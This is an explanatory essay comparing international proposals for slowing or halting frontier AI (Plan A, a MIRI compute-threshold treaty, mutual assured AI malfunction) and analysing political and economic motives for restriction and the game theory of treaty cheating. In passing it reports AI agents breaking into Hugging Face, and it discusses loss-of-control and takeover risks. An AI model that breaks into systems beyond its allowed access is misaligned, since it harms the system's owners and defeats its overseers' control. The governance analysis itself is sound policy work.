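Training then resumes under what the plan calls total research transparency. Frontier training centres publish what they are doing, including their model architectures, training methods and alignment techniques, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo. Data centres that serve customers stay private, and so do developers' model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. With the weights, a secret project could start from a finished frontier model, and a terrorist could remove its safeguards.

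The plan regulates AI through this openness and has no separate rulebook. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes transparency as the main way anyone decides on a regulation. Governments see each other's research, discuss whatever worries them, and may agree to ban it.

A group of states called the Consortium then steers AI development. It tries to get most progress from bigger training runs rather than better algorithms, because inspectors can count chips, while algorithms are information and can spread to secret projects, especially when everyone has to publish. The Consortium also wants the models it releases to the public to be bad at AI research, and at one point it pauses progress in capabilities altogether.

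The last part is a threat, "mutually assured compute destruction". Each country builds its new data centres where its rival could easily seize them, China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal collapses, American and Canadian forces move in on the Chinese data centres, and China destroys its own chips to keep them out of American hands. The same happens in reverse in Mongolia. Both countries lose the compute they would need for a race, so neither gains much by walking out. Destroying the chips could also undo progress if an AI turned out to be dangerous.

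Under the plan, Canada and Mongolia receive payments, jobs and a share in the new AI economy. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, finds this unrealistic because Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union all have their own interests and leverage, and would bargain over sovereignty, security guarantees and access to the technology. He is right that the plan makes these countries look too passive. Two other governments should not make such decisions for a democracy like Canada, whose government would have to tell its voters that it had agreed to host a Chinese data centre that foreign and Canadian troops might one day storm.

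### Who decides when the two countries disagree?

Plan A includes a dispute that *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review on the forum LessWrong, quotes at length. In 2031 a Chinese company gets promising early results in continual learning, which would let an AI keep learning from small amounts of data while it works. Because research is public, companies and nonprofits around the world notice quickly.

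The Chinese regulators think research on AI that learns on the job is fine, while the American regulators and the independent risk assessors in the United States want to ban it. Such an AI would be worth a great deal of money. But regulators have been approving models by studying them before release, which is much less useful if a model can pick up new abilities afterwards. Publishing the method would also help any secret project.

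In the scenario, an argument that has so far been open to everyone goes up to the American president, who calls Xi Jinping. They bargain, threaten and yell at each other, and Xi finally accepts a ban on condition that the United States does too. Regulators on both sides work out the details. The scenario generalizes this into a rule that a practice gets banned everywhere if most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider it unsafe.

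The critic objects that Plan A explains at length how each country would watch the other and how each could destroy the other's compute, but has almost nothing on how they would settle a disagreement before it came to that. The critic asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". International agreements normally narrow what the parties can fight about. The World Trade Organization (WTO), for example, was supposed to settle trade disputes by procedure so that the stronger country wouldn't simply get its way. A government considering Plan A would want to know what happens between noticing a problem and wrecking a large part of both economies.

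The critic also doubts that the missing procedure is an oversight, because any rule that suited the United States would probably not suit China. In the 2031 dispute, the United States would win if new techniques stayed banned until both countries approved them, while China would win if they stayed legal until both agreed to a ban. When there are only two members and each has a veto, the default settles every disagreement, so negotiating the default means fighting all the later disputes at once. A third country could break ties, but then the two most powerful states in the world would have to accept losing to its vote.

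Kokotajlo replied that the group had debated how much structure to include and thought it had made the best choice. He invited the critic to propose a better institution and said he would gladly adopt one that worked. Until then, he argued, research transparency and the threat to compute would significantly improve on the present, even if nations otherwise "just have to muddle through" case by case.

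This is a reasonable defence of the plan once it is running. A president who can see a dangerous training method and threaten to leave a deal over it has more influence than one who never hears about it. The WTO example also gives Kokotajlo some support. The United States blocked appointments to the organisation's appeals body until the body could no longer hear cases, which suggests that a written procedure restrains a great power only as long as that power accepts it.

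The critic also asked why anyone would sign. In a rejoinder, the critic imagines an official in Beijing or Washington comparing a vague danger from AI with the concrete danger that a rival will soon be able to cripple the country's economy. The rival might use that power for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, for instance, China might gain by triggering the destruction of both countries' compute. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can show whether missiles are in the air. The comparable alarm for AI would be a panel of experts who often disagree. Kokotajlo's reply doesn't answer this. The objection seems strong because loose rules, though easier to write than tight ones, are harder to trust when so much depends on them.

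A related dispute concerns which countries would have influence. One defence of the plan was that a consortium including some real democracies would be far less bad than a single global dictator. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that democracies other than the United States would have much influence, since China would object to being outvoted, and finds it unclear whether the plan predicts an influential role for them or only hopes for one. Their role matters a good deal for accountability. In the 2031 dispute, people everywhere can read the research and join the argument, which is much more than they can do today. But American voters can remove only one of the two men who settle it, Chinese citizens can remove neither, and the rest of the world must accept the result.

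Kokotajlo's interview with 80,000 Hours also covers the possibility that the United States would slow down first, so the agreement might not have to begin with a summit. If the slowdown came through legislation, Congress would have debated the limits before an American president offered them to China.

### A ban above a fixed amount of compute

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for many years, want to stop AI development instead of slowing it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a halt that could last for decades, until developers can build superintelligence safely. They concede that the political will for this doesn't exist yet.

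Their agreement sorts training runs by the amount of calculation involved:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs approval and has to accept monitoring.
- Below 10²², anyone may train a model without asking.

The upper limit, 10²⁴ operations, is low. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 20 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × (2 × 10¹⁰) × (8 × 10¹²) = 9.6 × 10²³ operations, just under the limit. A model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would take 24 times the limit. Some models that anyone could already download in 2025 also exceed it. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another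 on that scale.

The proposed limit is cautious because nobody knows how much training it takes to make a model dangerous. The thresholds can change after the agreement takes effect, for instance as algorithms improve.

To enforce the limits, the coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and inspect large clusters. Outside monitored buildings, nobody could gather more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. That cap fits the upper threshold fairly well. Even at a generous 10¹⁵ useful operations a second per chip, 16 chips would need 10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶), or about 6 × 10⁷ seconds, to reach the banned level, which is roughly two years. But they would pass the lower threshold in about a week, so the approval system for medium-sized runs would rely partly on people asking for approval.

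Counting chips doesn't stop someone from inventing a better algorithm, so MIRI's agreement also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or would undermine the monitoring. Inspectors would enforce the ban through interviews and whistleblowers, among other means. Plan A would require a developer who found a much more efficient way to train AI to publish it, whereas MIRI's agreement would probably make the research itself illegal.

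Readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued about whether to keep advanced algorithms secret. One wanted to forbid researchers to publish or teach them, much as the United States restricted what experts could reveal about radar and nuclear weapons. The project replied that such limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant warned that if only American and Chinese officials knew a very efficient algorithm, each government could run it without the other finding out. Secrecy may delay the risks, but it leaves the most dangerous knowledge with the two governments most able to use it.

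### Should development stop or continue slowly?

Plan A argues for continuing AI development slowly because treaties end. The START agreements on nuclear weapons fell apart after about thirty years. Even a well-run ban on frontier development, it argues, could plausibly collapse within a decade or so, and the race might then resume in worse conditions. It therefore proposes using the years of cooperation to build somewhat stronger models carefully and learn how to control them. Scher and colleagues reply, in effect, that nobody, including regulators, knows how to align advanced AI, so each stronger model is a gamble.

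Much depends on how long a deal would last and whether experience with stronger models makes the next ones safer. Neither side can prove it is right about these questions. The AI Futures Project concedes that a full halt "might even be better than Plan A", the plan it promotes.

The choice also affects how much discretion the people in charge have. Plan A requires a judgement about every new technique, and the people at the top decide the hard cases. Under a fixed ban, most decisions are made at the start. If the two governments later disagree about raising the limit, it presumably stays where it is. The MIRI agreement therefore has something close to the default rule that Plan A lacks, although officials would still have broad power to decide which research counts as dangerous.

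Scher and colleagues propose an agreement governed by an Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members and other powerful states possibly joining later. They say openly that this membership reflects who has power, and that limiting the number of parties needed to make a change keeps the agreement flexible. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections.

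Other countries are supposed to follow the same limits. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. So the coalition would offer security and access to AI infrastructure to states that join, and impose sanctions, visa bans and export controls on those that don't. As a last resort, it would disrupt their projects. A small country could therefore face punishment for breaking limits that two other countries set and can change.

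In their proposal, Scher and colleagues discuss a late-2025 statement in which tens of thousands of people called for a ban on superintelligence until there was scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". A legislative vote would be one way to test that support. In the United States, a formal treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present, but presidents also make international agreements without a Senate vote. Whether Americans had a say would depend on which kind of agreement the president chose and whether later changes to the thresholds went back to the Senate.

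### Threats without a treaty

The fourth design requires no signed agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that states can restrain one another by threatening sabotage. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a situation they call "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If an American project were close to superintelligence, the Chinese government would have a reason to sabotage it, because the United States might use the technology to dominate China, or might lose control of it and harm everyone. The United States would have the same reason to sabotage a Chinese project. The sabotage could range from a hidden cyberattack to missiles aimed at a data centre.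 If both governments understand this, neither should attempt a sudden dash for superintelligence.

They present this partly as a description of the existing situation between the leading AI powers. They also recommend ways to keep it stable, such as building data centres far from cities and making clear in advance which actions would provoke which response. The description could be wrong even if the advice is good, because a government might not notice a rival's project in time, or might not dare to attack a nuclear power over it.

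*AI 2027* cites the report at the point where China considers going to war if it can't get a mutual slowdown. The threat doesn't work. The American president races anyway, hoping that China won't attack and that he can still make a deal if things get too dangerous. This is fiction, but a leader could plausibly reason this way.

The threat restricts a rival's bid for dominance and leaves ordinary AI products alone. But no agreed number marks where ordinary development ends, so each government draws the line for itself and changes it when it likes. The critic's point about radar is even more serious here than under Plan A, which would at least let the two countries read each other's research. Without a treaty, they would have to rely on spies, and bad intelligence could lead one of them to bomb a data centre where nothing unusual was happening.

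This design is hardly a bargain, and it gives the public even less of a role than the other three do. It has no text for a legislature to ratify or repeal. Voters could in principle hold a president accountable for ordering covert sabotage, but only if they found out about it. The companies whose data centres became targets might not hear about it beforehand either.

Hendrycks's own centre has since proposed a negotiated slowdown. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) respond to sceptics who say that a deal with China would need futuristic technology to prevent cheating. They propose that both countries give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. This is much closer to the embedded evaluators that Amodei asked for a month later than to a threat of missile strikes, and it would give the two governments a way to respond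 to a suspicious project without sabotaging it.

The last column of the table lists points at which the public could influence a decision, including informal ones.

| Design | Forecast or recommendation | What it restricts | Who decides | Who enforces | Where the public enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Forecast | At first, OpenBrain's strongest model; later, which AIs can run on American and Chinese chips | An Oversight Committee, eventually of 10 to 20 executives and officials; AIs negotiate the treaty | The president at home; special chips and a jointly designed AI under the treaty | Pressure before the vote to slow down; the 2028 election, with little information |
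| AI 2040: Plan A | Recommendation, with forecasts of how China would behave | All new training at first; later, any technique that governments agree to ban | The Consortium, with the American and Chinese leaders settling hard cases | National regulators, backed by the threat to destroy compute | Anyone can read the research and join the debate; voters can remove some of the leaders |
| Agreement by Scher and colleagues | Recommendation | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and research towards superintelligence | An Executive Council, at first the United States and China | Coalition states, through inspections, sanctions and, as a last resort, disruption | A vote on joining, if a government holds one |
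| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Description of the present, with recommendations | A rival's bid for dominance through AI | Each government separately | The same governments, through sabotage | Elections, if voters find out what happened |

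## Why would powerful actors restrict AI, and why would they refuse?

A bargain on the scale of Plan A or the MIRI agreement needs presidents, executives and investors to hold back a technology that many of them are spending heavily to build. They might do so because they fear a catastrophe, fear losing power, or expect to profit from shutting out rivals. One person can easily have all three motives, and the mix affects the terms. Someone afraid of a catastrophe wants limits on the strongest models, including their own, while someone who wants protection from competitors would rather limit everyone else.

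### Fear of catastrophe

Some executives were warning about AI well before the summer's incidents. In 2023 Dario Amodei told a Senate committee that people could misuse AI on a grand scale in cybersecurity, nuclear technology, chemistry and biology, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, which is hostile to him. In January 2026 he published a 38-page essay on the "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilisation-level damage without quick and smart intervention, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). So he didn't invent the fear for the September debate. But his company presents itself as the careful one and has benefited from sounding worried all along, and Quartz read the January essay partly as "a positioning statement".

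Actions that set a company back are better evidence of its motives than essays. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model improves by trial and error), slowed its other development and stopped work on its next model for a time, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. That gave competitors time to catch up. OpenAI also had a more ordinary reason to stop, since a second break-in could have led to more lawsuits and angrier regulators.

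Jacob Coxon also gave something up when he resigned from Anthropic. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) presents his resignation as suspicious. Coxon had worked there for four months at most, and the Wall Street Journal published its story 18 minutes before he posted. The first three accounts to spread his post belonged to people whose groups receive money through a fund that directs the giving of Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic. These details suggest that somebody planned the publicity, but they provide little evidence about whether Coxon believes what he wrote.

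The motives behind AI safety funding are similarly ambiguous. Townhall puts Dustin Moskovitz's spending on safety advocacy at more than $1 billion, and he was also an early investor in Anthropic. He may be paying for rules that would protect his investment, or he may have worried about AI first and then backed the developer he thought would be most careful.

An executive who fears AI may still keep building it. Suppose she thinks AI development has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. If her company stopped alone, the others would carry on and the risk might fall only to 9%. If they all stopped, it might fall to 2%. She could reasonably keep building while asking for an agreement to stop. But an executive who had no such fear and just wanted to look responsible would do the same.

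### Why a ruler would block a useful technology

Fear of losing power has a longer record as a motive for restricting technology. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) explain why rulers have kept their countries poor even though a richer country would pay them more tax. They argue that a ruler blocks a technology when adopting it makes losing power more likely, which they call the "political replacement effect."

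New technology can threaten rulers by enriching a rival group, as industry enriched the middle class in nineteenth-century Europe. It can also make rebellion harder to predict. A king who knows which provinces are rebellious can station his army there, but once factories and railways have changed the country, he may have to spread the same soldiers everywhere.

Suppose, in a simplified version of the model, that a technology would bring the ruler a gain of 10 but raise his risk of losing power by 15 percentage points. If staying in power is worth 100 to him, his expected loss is 0.15 × 100 = 15. The loss is greater than the gain, so he blocks the technology, however much it would benefit everyone else.

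In theory, the people who would gain from a new technology could pay a ruler not to block it. Acemoglu and Robinson think such a deal would fail because nobody can credibly promise to keep paying a ruler who has lost power. They therefore expect more resistance from people who would lose political power than from people who would only lose money. The British landed aristocracy supported industrialisation even though it reduced the value of their land, because they kept control of politics and could protect their own interests.

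The threat from a foreign rival can reverse the ruler's decision. Suppose blocking the technology also adds 10 percentage points to the risk that a more advanced state defeats him. If he blocks it, he forgoes the gain of 10 and loses another 0.10 × 100 = 10 in expectation, for a total of 20. That is more than the 15 he would still lose by adopting, so he adopts.

This helps explain why a government that dislikes AI might still race to build it. An agreement between rivals could change that. If the ruler could be sure that the other state would hold back too, the extra 10 points of risk would disappear and he would go back to blocking AI. Two governments could therefore agree to restrict AI mainly to protect themselves from their own citizens, while publicly citing safety.

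### Railways in Austria and Russia

After the French Revolution, officials under Emperor Francis I of Austria feared that industry would create a class of factory workers who would carry revolutionary ideas, so they opposed large enterprises and tried to keep the population on the land. When Francis saw plans for a steam railway, he refused permission "lest revolution might come into the country". According to Acemoglu and Robinson, Austria's first steam railway was built only after he died in 1835. The government kept much the same policies until the revolution of 1848, then freed the peasants and started promoting industry.

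Nicholas I, who ruled Russia from 1825 to 1855, had similar worries. His government feared that industry would gather discontented workers in the cities and that railways would let them move around. Acemoglu and Robinson say Russia built only one railway line during his reign. That looks like an undercount, since a short line outside St Petersburg opened in 1837 and the line to Moscow in 1851, but Russia still built very little railway for its size.

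Russia then lost the Crimean War. Nicholas's successor, Alexander II, concluded that technological backwardness had left the country open to attack, and he began building railways on a large scale, freed the serfs and reformed the courts. Japan's rulers changed course for a similar reason after an American fleet arrived in 1853. But Nicholas's fears were well founded. Industry brought unrest to the cities, and in 1905 Russia had a revolution.

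### How political competition changes the decision

Acemoglu and Robinson found that rulers who face a great deal of political competition adopt new technology, and so do rulers who face almost none. Rulers in between may block it, so greater security does not always make a ruler more likely to block new technology.

The table applies their formula to a technology that raises a ruler's income from 100 to 110 but halves any advantage he has over challengers. The ruler's payoff is his income multiplied by his chance of staying in power.

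| Ruler's position | Chance of keeping power if he adopts | Chance if he blocks | Payoff from adopting | Payoff from blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advantage over challengers | 50% | 40% | 55 | 40 |
| Some advantage | 70% | 80% | 77 | 80 |
| Completely secure | 100% | 100% | 110 | 100 |

A ruler with no advantage over rivals has to adopt new technology, because citizens will otherwise replace him with someone who will. A secure ruler can adopt it and take the extra income without worrying. Only a ruler with some advantage has both a position to protect and a real chance of losing it, so he blocks the technology. Blocking also becomes more likely as the rewards of office grow. Russian and Austrian landowners lived off near-feudal labour, so they had more to lose than British aristocrats, who had spread their wealth more widely.

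Acemoglu and Robinson call their reading of history "necessarily speculative" and say it needs statistical testing. Leonida, Patti and Navarra (2012), in *Testing the political replacement effect*, tested the idea on 102 countries between 1980 and 2005 and reported strong support for it. But they studied market-oriented economic reform, so their result is only indirect evidence about governments and new machines.

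The model fits the United States reasonably well. An American president faces strong competition at home and a serious rival abroad, and both push him towards adopting AI. But the model assumes that citizens know the technology will make them richer and that they reward whoever brings it. Americans are less sure about AI. In a Pew survey cited in a Townhall article, 40% expected it to hurt society. If that share grows, competition for votes could push a president towards restriction instead.

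AI might also strengthen a ruler by replacing some of the officials and soldiers who could refuse an order. Railways didn't do this, and they brought workers together. A ruler who expected AI to have this effect would have a selfish reason to adopt it quickly.

A more basic difference is that the model assumes the technology always benefits society, so blocking it is always a mistake. If AI might kill most people, a ruler who blocks it to save his own position could be benefiting everyone. The model can help predict who will want restrictions, but it can't show whether the restrictions are wise.

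### Lawyers with nothing to lose

AI may also threaten people lower down in the elite. Peter Turchin, who studies why societies break down, argues that the disruption a technology causes depends on how much social power its victims have. Between 1900 and 1960, cars and tractors helped cut the number of horses in the United States from 21 million to 3 million, and the horses had no power to resist. Men without college degrees have also done badly since the 1970s, but Turchin thinks the political system has absorbed their discontent more easily because they lacked leaders to organise it.

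Generative AI threatens the jobs of people with advanced degrees, who have the skills and connections to organise. Turchin worries most about young lawyers, noting that Robespierre, Lenin and Castro all trained in law. The United States already produces more lawyers than it has good jobs for, and their number rose from 1.5 per thousand people in 1970 to about 4 in 2010. Turchin cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44% of legal work. This could leave a large group of ambitious people with heavy debts and poor prospects, whom he calls "counter-elites" when they turn against the system.

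This is a forecast, and Turchin's evidence comes mostly from before AI could do much legal work. He also agreed with a reader that the number of Americans at the most rebellious age is now falling, though he doesn't think age is the main cause of unrest.

Turchin predicts unrest, not a bargain to restrict AI, and he has no confidence that American politics could defuse the unrest. Still, his argument suggests two ways restrictions could come about. Governments might slow AI down because they fear an uprising led by unemployed graduates. Or the graduates might act first, using professional bodies and legislatures full of lawyers to win rules that reserve certain work for humans. Those rules would protect their jobs but might not make frontier AI any safer.

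### Bootleggers and Baptists

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, described the alliance that forms when some people support a rule on moral grounds and others support it because they profit from it. Economists use his title as the name for this alliance. In the American South, Baptists campaigned for laws that closed bars on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the laws because they closed competing sellers for a day. Regulators were also content, since they could easily check whether a bar was closed.

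Yandle came to the idea after he joined a government body in 1976 to review costly regulations. He had expected to teach regulators some economics, but he found that many of them already knew plenty, and that some companies were afraid he would get rid of the rules. He concluded that a carefully written regulation can protect a company from competition while the public believes it serves only the common good.

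The bootleggers-and-Baptists theory works best where the public has a real worry, because nobody would follow the bootleggers alone. Yandle himself later called it "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*. It is hard to apply to AI because the same person can be both bootlegger and Baptist. A chief executive may sincerely fear superintelligence and also own many shares in a company that would benefit from slower competition. That commercial interest doesn't show the fear is unfounded, since alcohol was harmful even though bootleggers profited from banning it.

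### The charge of a cartel

Critics of pacing think the push for it comes mainly from companies that would profit. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told the companies to "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel", according to Townhall. A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to limit competition among themselves, usually to raise profits. Whether pacing would break competition law is a separate question from whether the companies want it for the money.

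The American Conservative makes the fullest case that developers have a financial motive to restrict AI. Frontier developers lose money because each must train ever bigger models to keep up with the others. OpenAI had record revenue in the second quarter of 2026, but its costs grew faster. If all the developers slowed down together, each could spend less without falling behind. Townhall estimates that Anthropic lost between $10 billion and $15 billion from 2021 to 2025 and says OpenAI was on course to lose about $14 billion in 2026.

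Embedded evaluators could help such a cartel work. The American Conservative compares them with the published rates that American railway companies once lobbied for. The companies had been trying to keep prices high, but individual companies kept offering secret discounts. Once every company had to publish its rates, they could no longer do this. Similarly, an evaluator who can confirm that a rival has stopped training could reassure a cartel's members that nobody is secretly competing. This is uncomfortable for supporters of pacing, who want evaluators for almost exactly this purpose.

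Shared safety standards raise a similar problem. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* points out that a company that helps decide how safe a model must be before release also influences when its competitors can release theirs. Audits can also hurt small companies more. A $5 million audit would cost a company with $10 billion in revenue 0.05% of its revenue, but a company with $10 million would pay half of its revenue. Townhall contrasts audits with liability, which grows with the harm a product does and would therefore cost large developers more. It notes that Amodei calls for transparency and audits in his essay but doesn't mention product liability.

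### The companies' answer, and what pacing would cost them

In the passages his critics quote, Amodei answers that the coordination would be limited and public. He asked for a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law for certain safety conversations. He wanted the government to mediate these conversations or at least permit them, whereas companies that fix prices usually prefer to keep the government out. He also thought regulation would work better than a voluntary deal.

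That defence is incomplete, because governments have sometimes run cartels themselves. During the Depression, Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, proposed trade associations that would keep prices high with government help. His plan shaped the National Recovery Administration, which The American Conservative cites as a precedent for Amodei's proposal.

The effect on small companies depends heavily on how large a model must be before the rules apply. If they cover only frontier models, a startup training something much smaller is exempt, and the burden falls on the leaders and anyone trying to catch up with them. Townhall argues that Meta has the most to lose because it gives away open models, which Townhall says trail the best closed models by about four months. Meta made more than $60 billion in profit in 2025, so it could certainly afford an auditor, but a rule that made open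 release illegal or impractical would threaten its approach.

The four-month gap also means that pacing could be expensive for the companies accused of wanting it. If OpenAI and Anthropic delayed their next models by six months and nobody else did, open models could overtake them, and they would lose customers who pay extra for the best model. The plan makes money for them only if the limits also bind Meta, xAI and Chinese developers, which is why critics look closely at who would be covered. But a sincere safety advocate would want to cover the same companies, since the danger of a model doesn't depend on who builds it.

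Slower progress could also cost the owners more than it saved them. Anthropic is preparing a share sale that could reportedly value it at about $1 trillion. Investors would hardly pay that for a company with a history of large losses unless they expected much better products. If pacing saved a company of that value $10 billion a year in training costs but lowered its valuation by 10%, its owners would be $100 billion worse off on paper. The cartel explanation is plausible for a company running out of money, but much less so for one whose investors are paying for rapid growth.

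### Reasons to refuse

Plan A predicts that the leading AI companies will strongly oppose its proposal. It says the proposal should appeal to anyone who worries about losing control of AI or about a few people gaining too much power, except the people who would gain that power. It also predicts that those people will convince themselves that a different strategy, which leaves them in charge, is best for humanity. If so, executives who oppose the proposal may well be sincere, and asking them whether they are won't help much.

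A company that expects to build the first superintelligence has nearly the reverse of the tsar's problem. Nicholas I already had power and feared that railways would take it away. The company expects to gain more power than it now has, so it is threatened by restrictions on the technology. Plan A would also make frontier companies publish their training methods, which are among their most valuable secrets.

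Investors have their own reasons to resist. Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI and shares in its revenue until 2030, according to AI Central, and Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026. Much of that gain is a rise in share value that depends on continued growth. Companies are also investing about $700 billion in data centres this year, according to Townhall. A strict limit on training might leave those buildings and chips partly idle, but the companies would still have to pay for them. Directors who agreed to such a limit could face shareholder lawsuits, and Holland & Knight lists directors' duties to shareholders among the legal risks of pacing.

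A planned share sale makes a company's motives harder to judge. Anthropic was aiming to sell shares in October, and its filing was expected to list public backlash against AI as a business risk. A call for restraint might calm that backlash or scare off investors who want growth. OpenAI postponed its own sale to 2027 and mentioned safety concerns. The American Conservative suggests that growing losses were part of the reason, and the delay is consistent with both explanations.

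The US administration openly opposes a slowdown. At the White House meeting in September, Trump said "We do not surrender to fears" about what technologies will do, and he has argued that restrictions would weaken the United States against China. Yaël Ossowski, who wrote the later Townhall article, welcomed this as a defence of open competition against a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump's reasoning also resembles that of the tsar who builds railways after losing a war, except that Trump wants to build before he loses. As long as he believes falling behind China is the greater danger, warnings about AI alone probably won't change his mind.

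### How to tell restraint from self-interest

The investor Michael Burry has dismissed the companies' warnings as "hype and puffery". Goble (2026), in *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide*, suggests asking whether the rules would hold back today's leaders or mainly obstruct their challengers, instead of guessing at motives.

Many rules would both address fears of superintelligence and protect leading AI companies from competition. The clearest sign of a leading company's motives is how its proposed rule would affect its own next model. A limit just above its current plans requires no sacrifice, but it is giving something up for its principles if it would have to cancel a training run to comply. Exempting developers well below the frontier would also be a good sign, because restricting them does little to address fears of superintelligence and helps incumbents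 a lot.

A company that holds back a model on its own gives stronger evidence that it will put restraint ahead of profit than one that supports a rule for everyone. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra without waiting for its competitors, but internal tests had shown problems with the model, so releasing it might have been bad business anyway. A more convincing case would be a company that delayed a model its customers wanted while it was losing ground to a rival, with no scandal to explain the delay.

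A company's choice of evaluator would also indicate whether it wanted a real check. Sacks objected that METR was too closely connected with Anthropic's investors and staff. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative traces part of its funding to an organisation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. The magazine also says that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. Spending that much could suggest that Anthropic takes evaluation seriously, but Accenture would risk a large contract by writing a damning report. A company that wanted a real check should be willing to let a public body choose the evaluator and pay it from a levy on the industry.

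A company could also support liability for the harm its models cause, and its lobbyists could privately support the bills its chief executive supports publicly. Failing to mention liability in one essay proves little, but opposing a liability bill would be more serious.

Finally, how companies use the money a slowdown saves can indicate their motive. If safety is the reason for the slowdown, spending on safety research should rise as spending on training falls, and companies should share what they learn with competitors. If profit is the reason, research budgets should shrink and prices should rise. Outsiders can't easily check this while the companies are private. A public share sale would help, because listed companies have to publish audited accounts, although these may not report safety research separately.

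## What would keep such a bargain from collapsing?

If two rival powers sign a limit on frontier AI, whether out of fear or for profit, each will then be tempted to cheat, because each gains most by continuing development while the other holds back. The bargain will last only if both expect to lose more by cheating than they would gain.

### The gain from cheating

Game theorists study this problem as a repeated game, in which the same players face the same choice again and again. Suppose that every three months, each side gets 6 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one side cheats by racing, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. A single round of this game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, since 10 beats 6 and 2 beats 0, so both race and get 2 when they could have had 6.

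Repetition helps because a side that cheats risks losing the benefits of future cooperation. Suppose that once a side discovers cheating, it leaves the deal and both sides race from then on. The strength of that threat depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of one unit of payoff next period. With a δ of 0.9, a payoff of 10 next period is worth 9 now. Leaders have a low δ if they are impatient or expect the deal to collapse soon anyway.

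A side that always complies gets 6 in every period, which is worth

6 + 6δ + 6δ² + … = 6 / (1 − δ).

If discovery takes k periods, a cheat gets 10 for k periods and 2 in every period after that, which is worth

[10(1 − δᵏ) + 2δᵏ] / (1 − δ).

Complying is at least as good as cheating if 6 ≥ 10 − 8δᵏ, or

δᵏ ≥ (10 − 6) / (10 − 2) = 0.5.

δ must be at least 0.5 if discovery takes one period, and at least the fourth root of 0.5, or about 0.84, if it takes four. So quick discovery can keep even fairly impatient leaders in a deal. If there is a 10% chance each quarter that the deal will collapse for unrelated reasons, and the leaders are otherwise perfectly patient, δ is 0.9. Inspectors then have six quarters to find a cheat, because 0.9⁶ is about 0.53, which is above 0.5, and 0.9⁷ is about 0.48, which is below it.

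### When one lead is enough

All this assumes that the honest side can still retaliate when it discovers the cheating. Suppose instead that a cheat who stays hidden long enough builds superintelligence and nobody can ever catch up. The cheat then gets 10 in every period, worth 10 / (1 − δ), while complying is still worth 6 / (1 − δ), so cheating is better for every value of δ. Patience makes the problem worse, because a patient leader cares more about a permanent gain.

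In a less extreme case, one period of cheating brings a permanent lead with probability q, and otherwise the other side discovers it. The condition for restraint becomes δ(1 − q) ≥ 0.5. If q is above one half, even a perfectly patient leader would cheat.

Inspectors have to find a secret project before its lead becomes decisive, and nobody knows how long they would have. If AI improves gradually, the other side has time to notice and catch up. A sudden jump, perhaps from AI systems speeding up AI research, would leave much less time. Plan A's threat to destroy both countries' compute is partly meant to keep retaliation possible after a breach.

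### How beliefs about danger change the game

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, also known as an assurance game, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears the other will race.

Two governments face a different game depending on how dangerous they think AI is. Suppose a country that races alone still wins 10 if all goes well, but has a probability p of losing control of its AI. Its leader values that catastrophe at −50. Racing alone is then worth 10(1 − p) − 50p, or 10 − 60p. The table keeps the other payoffs the same for simplicity.

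| | Hold back | Race, believing the risk is 5% | Race, believing the risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other side holds back | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| The other side races | 0 | 2 | 2 |

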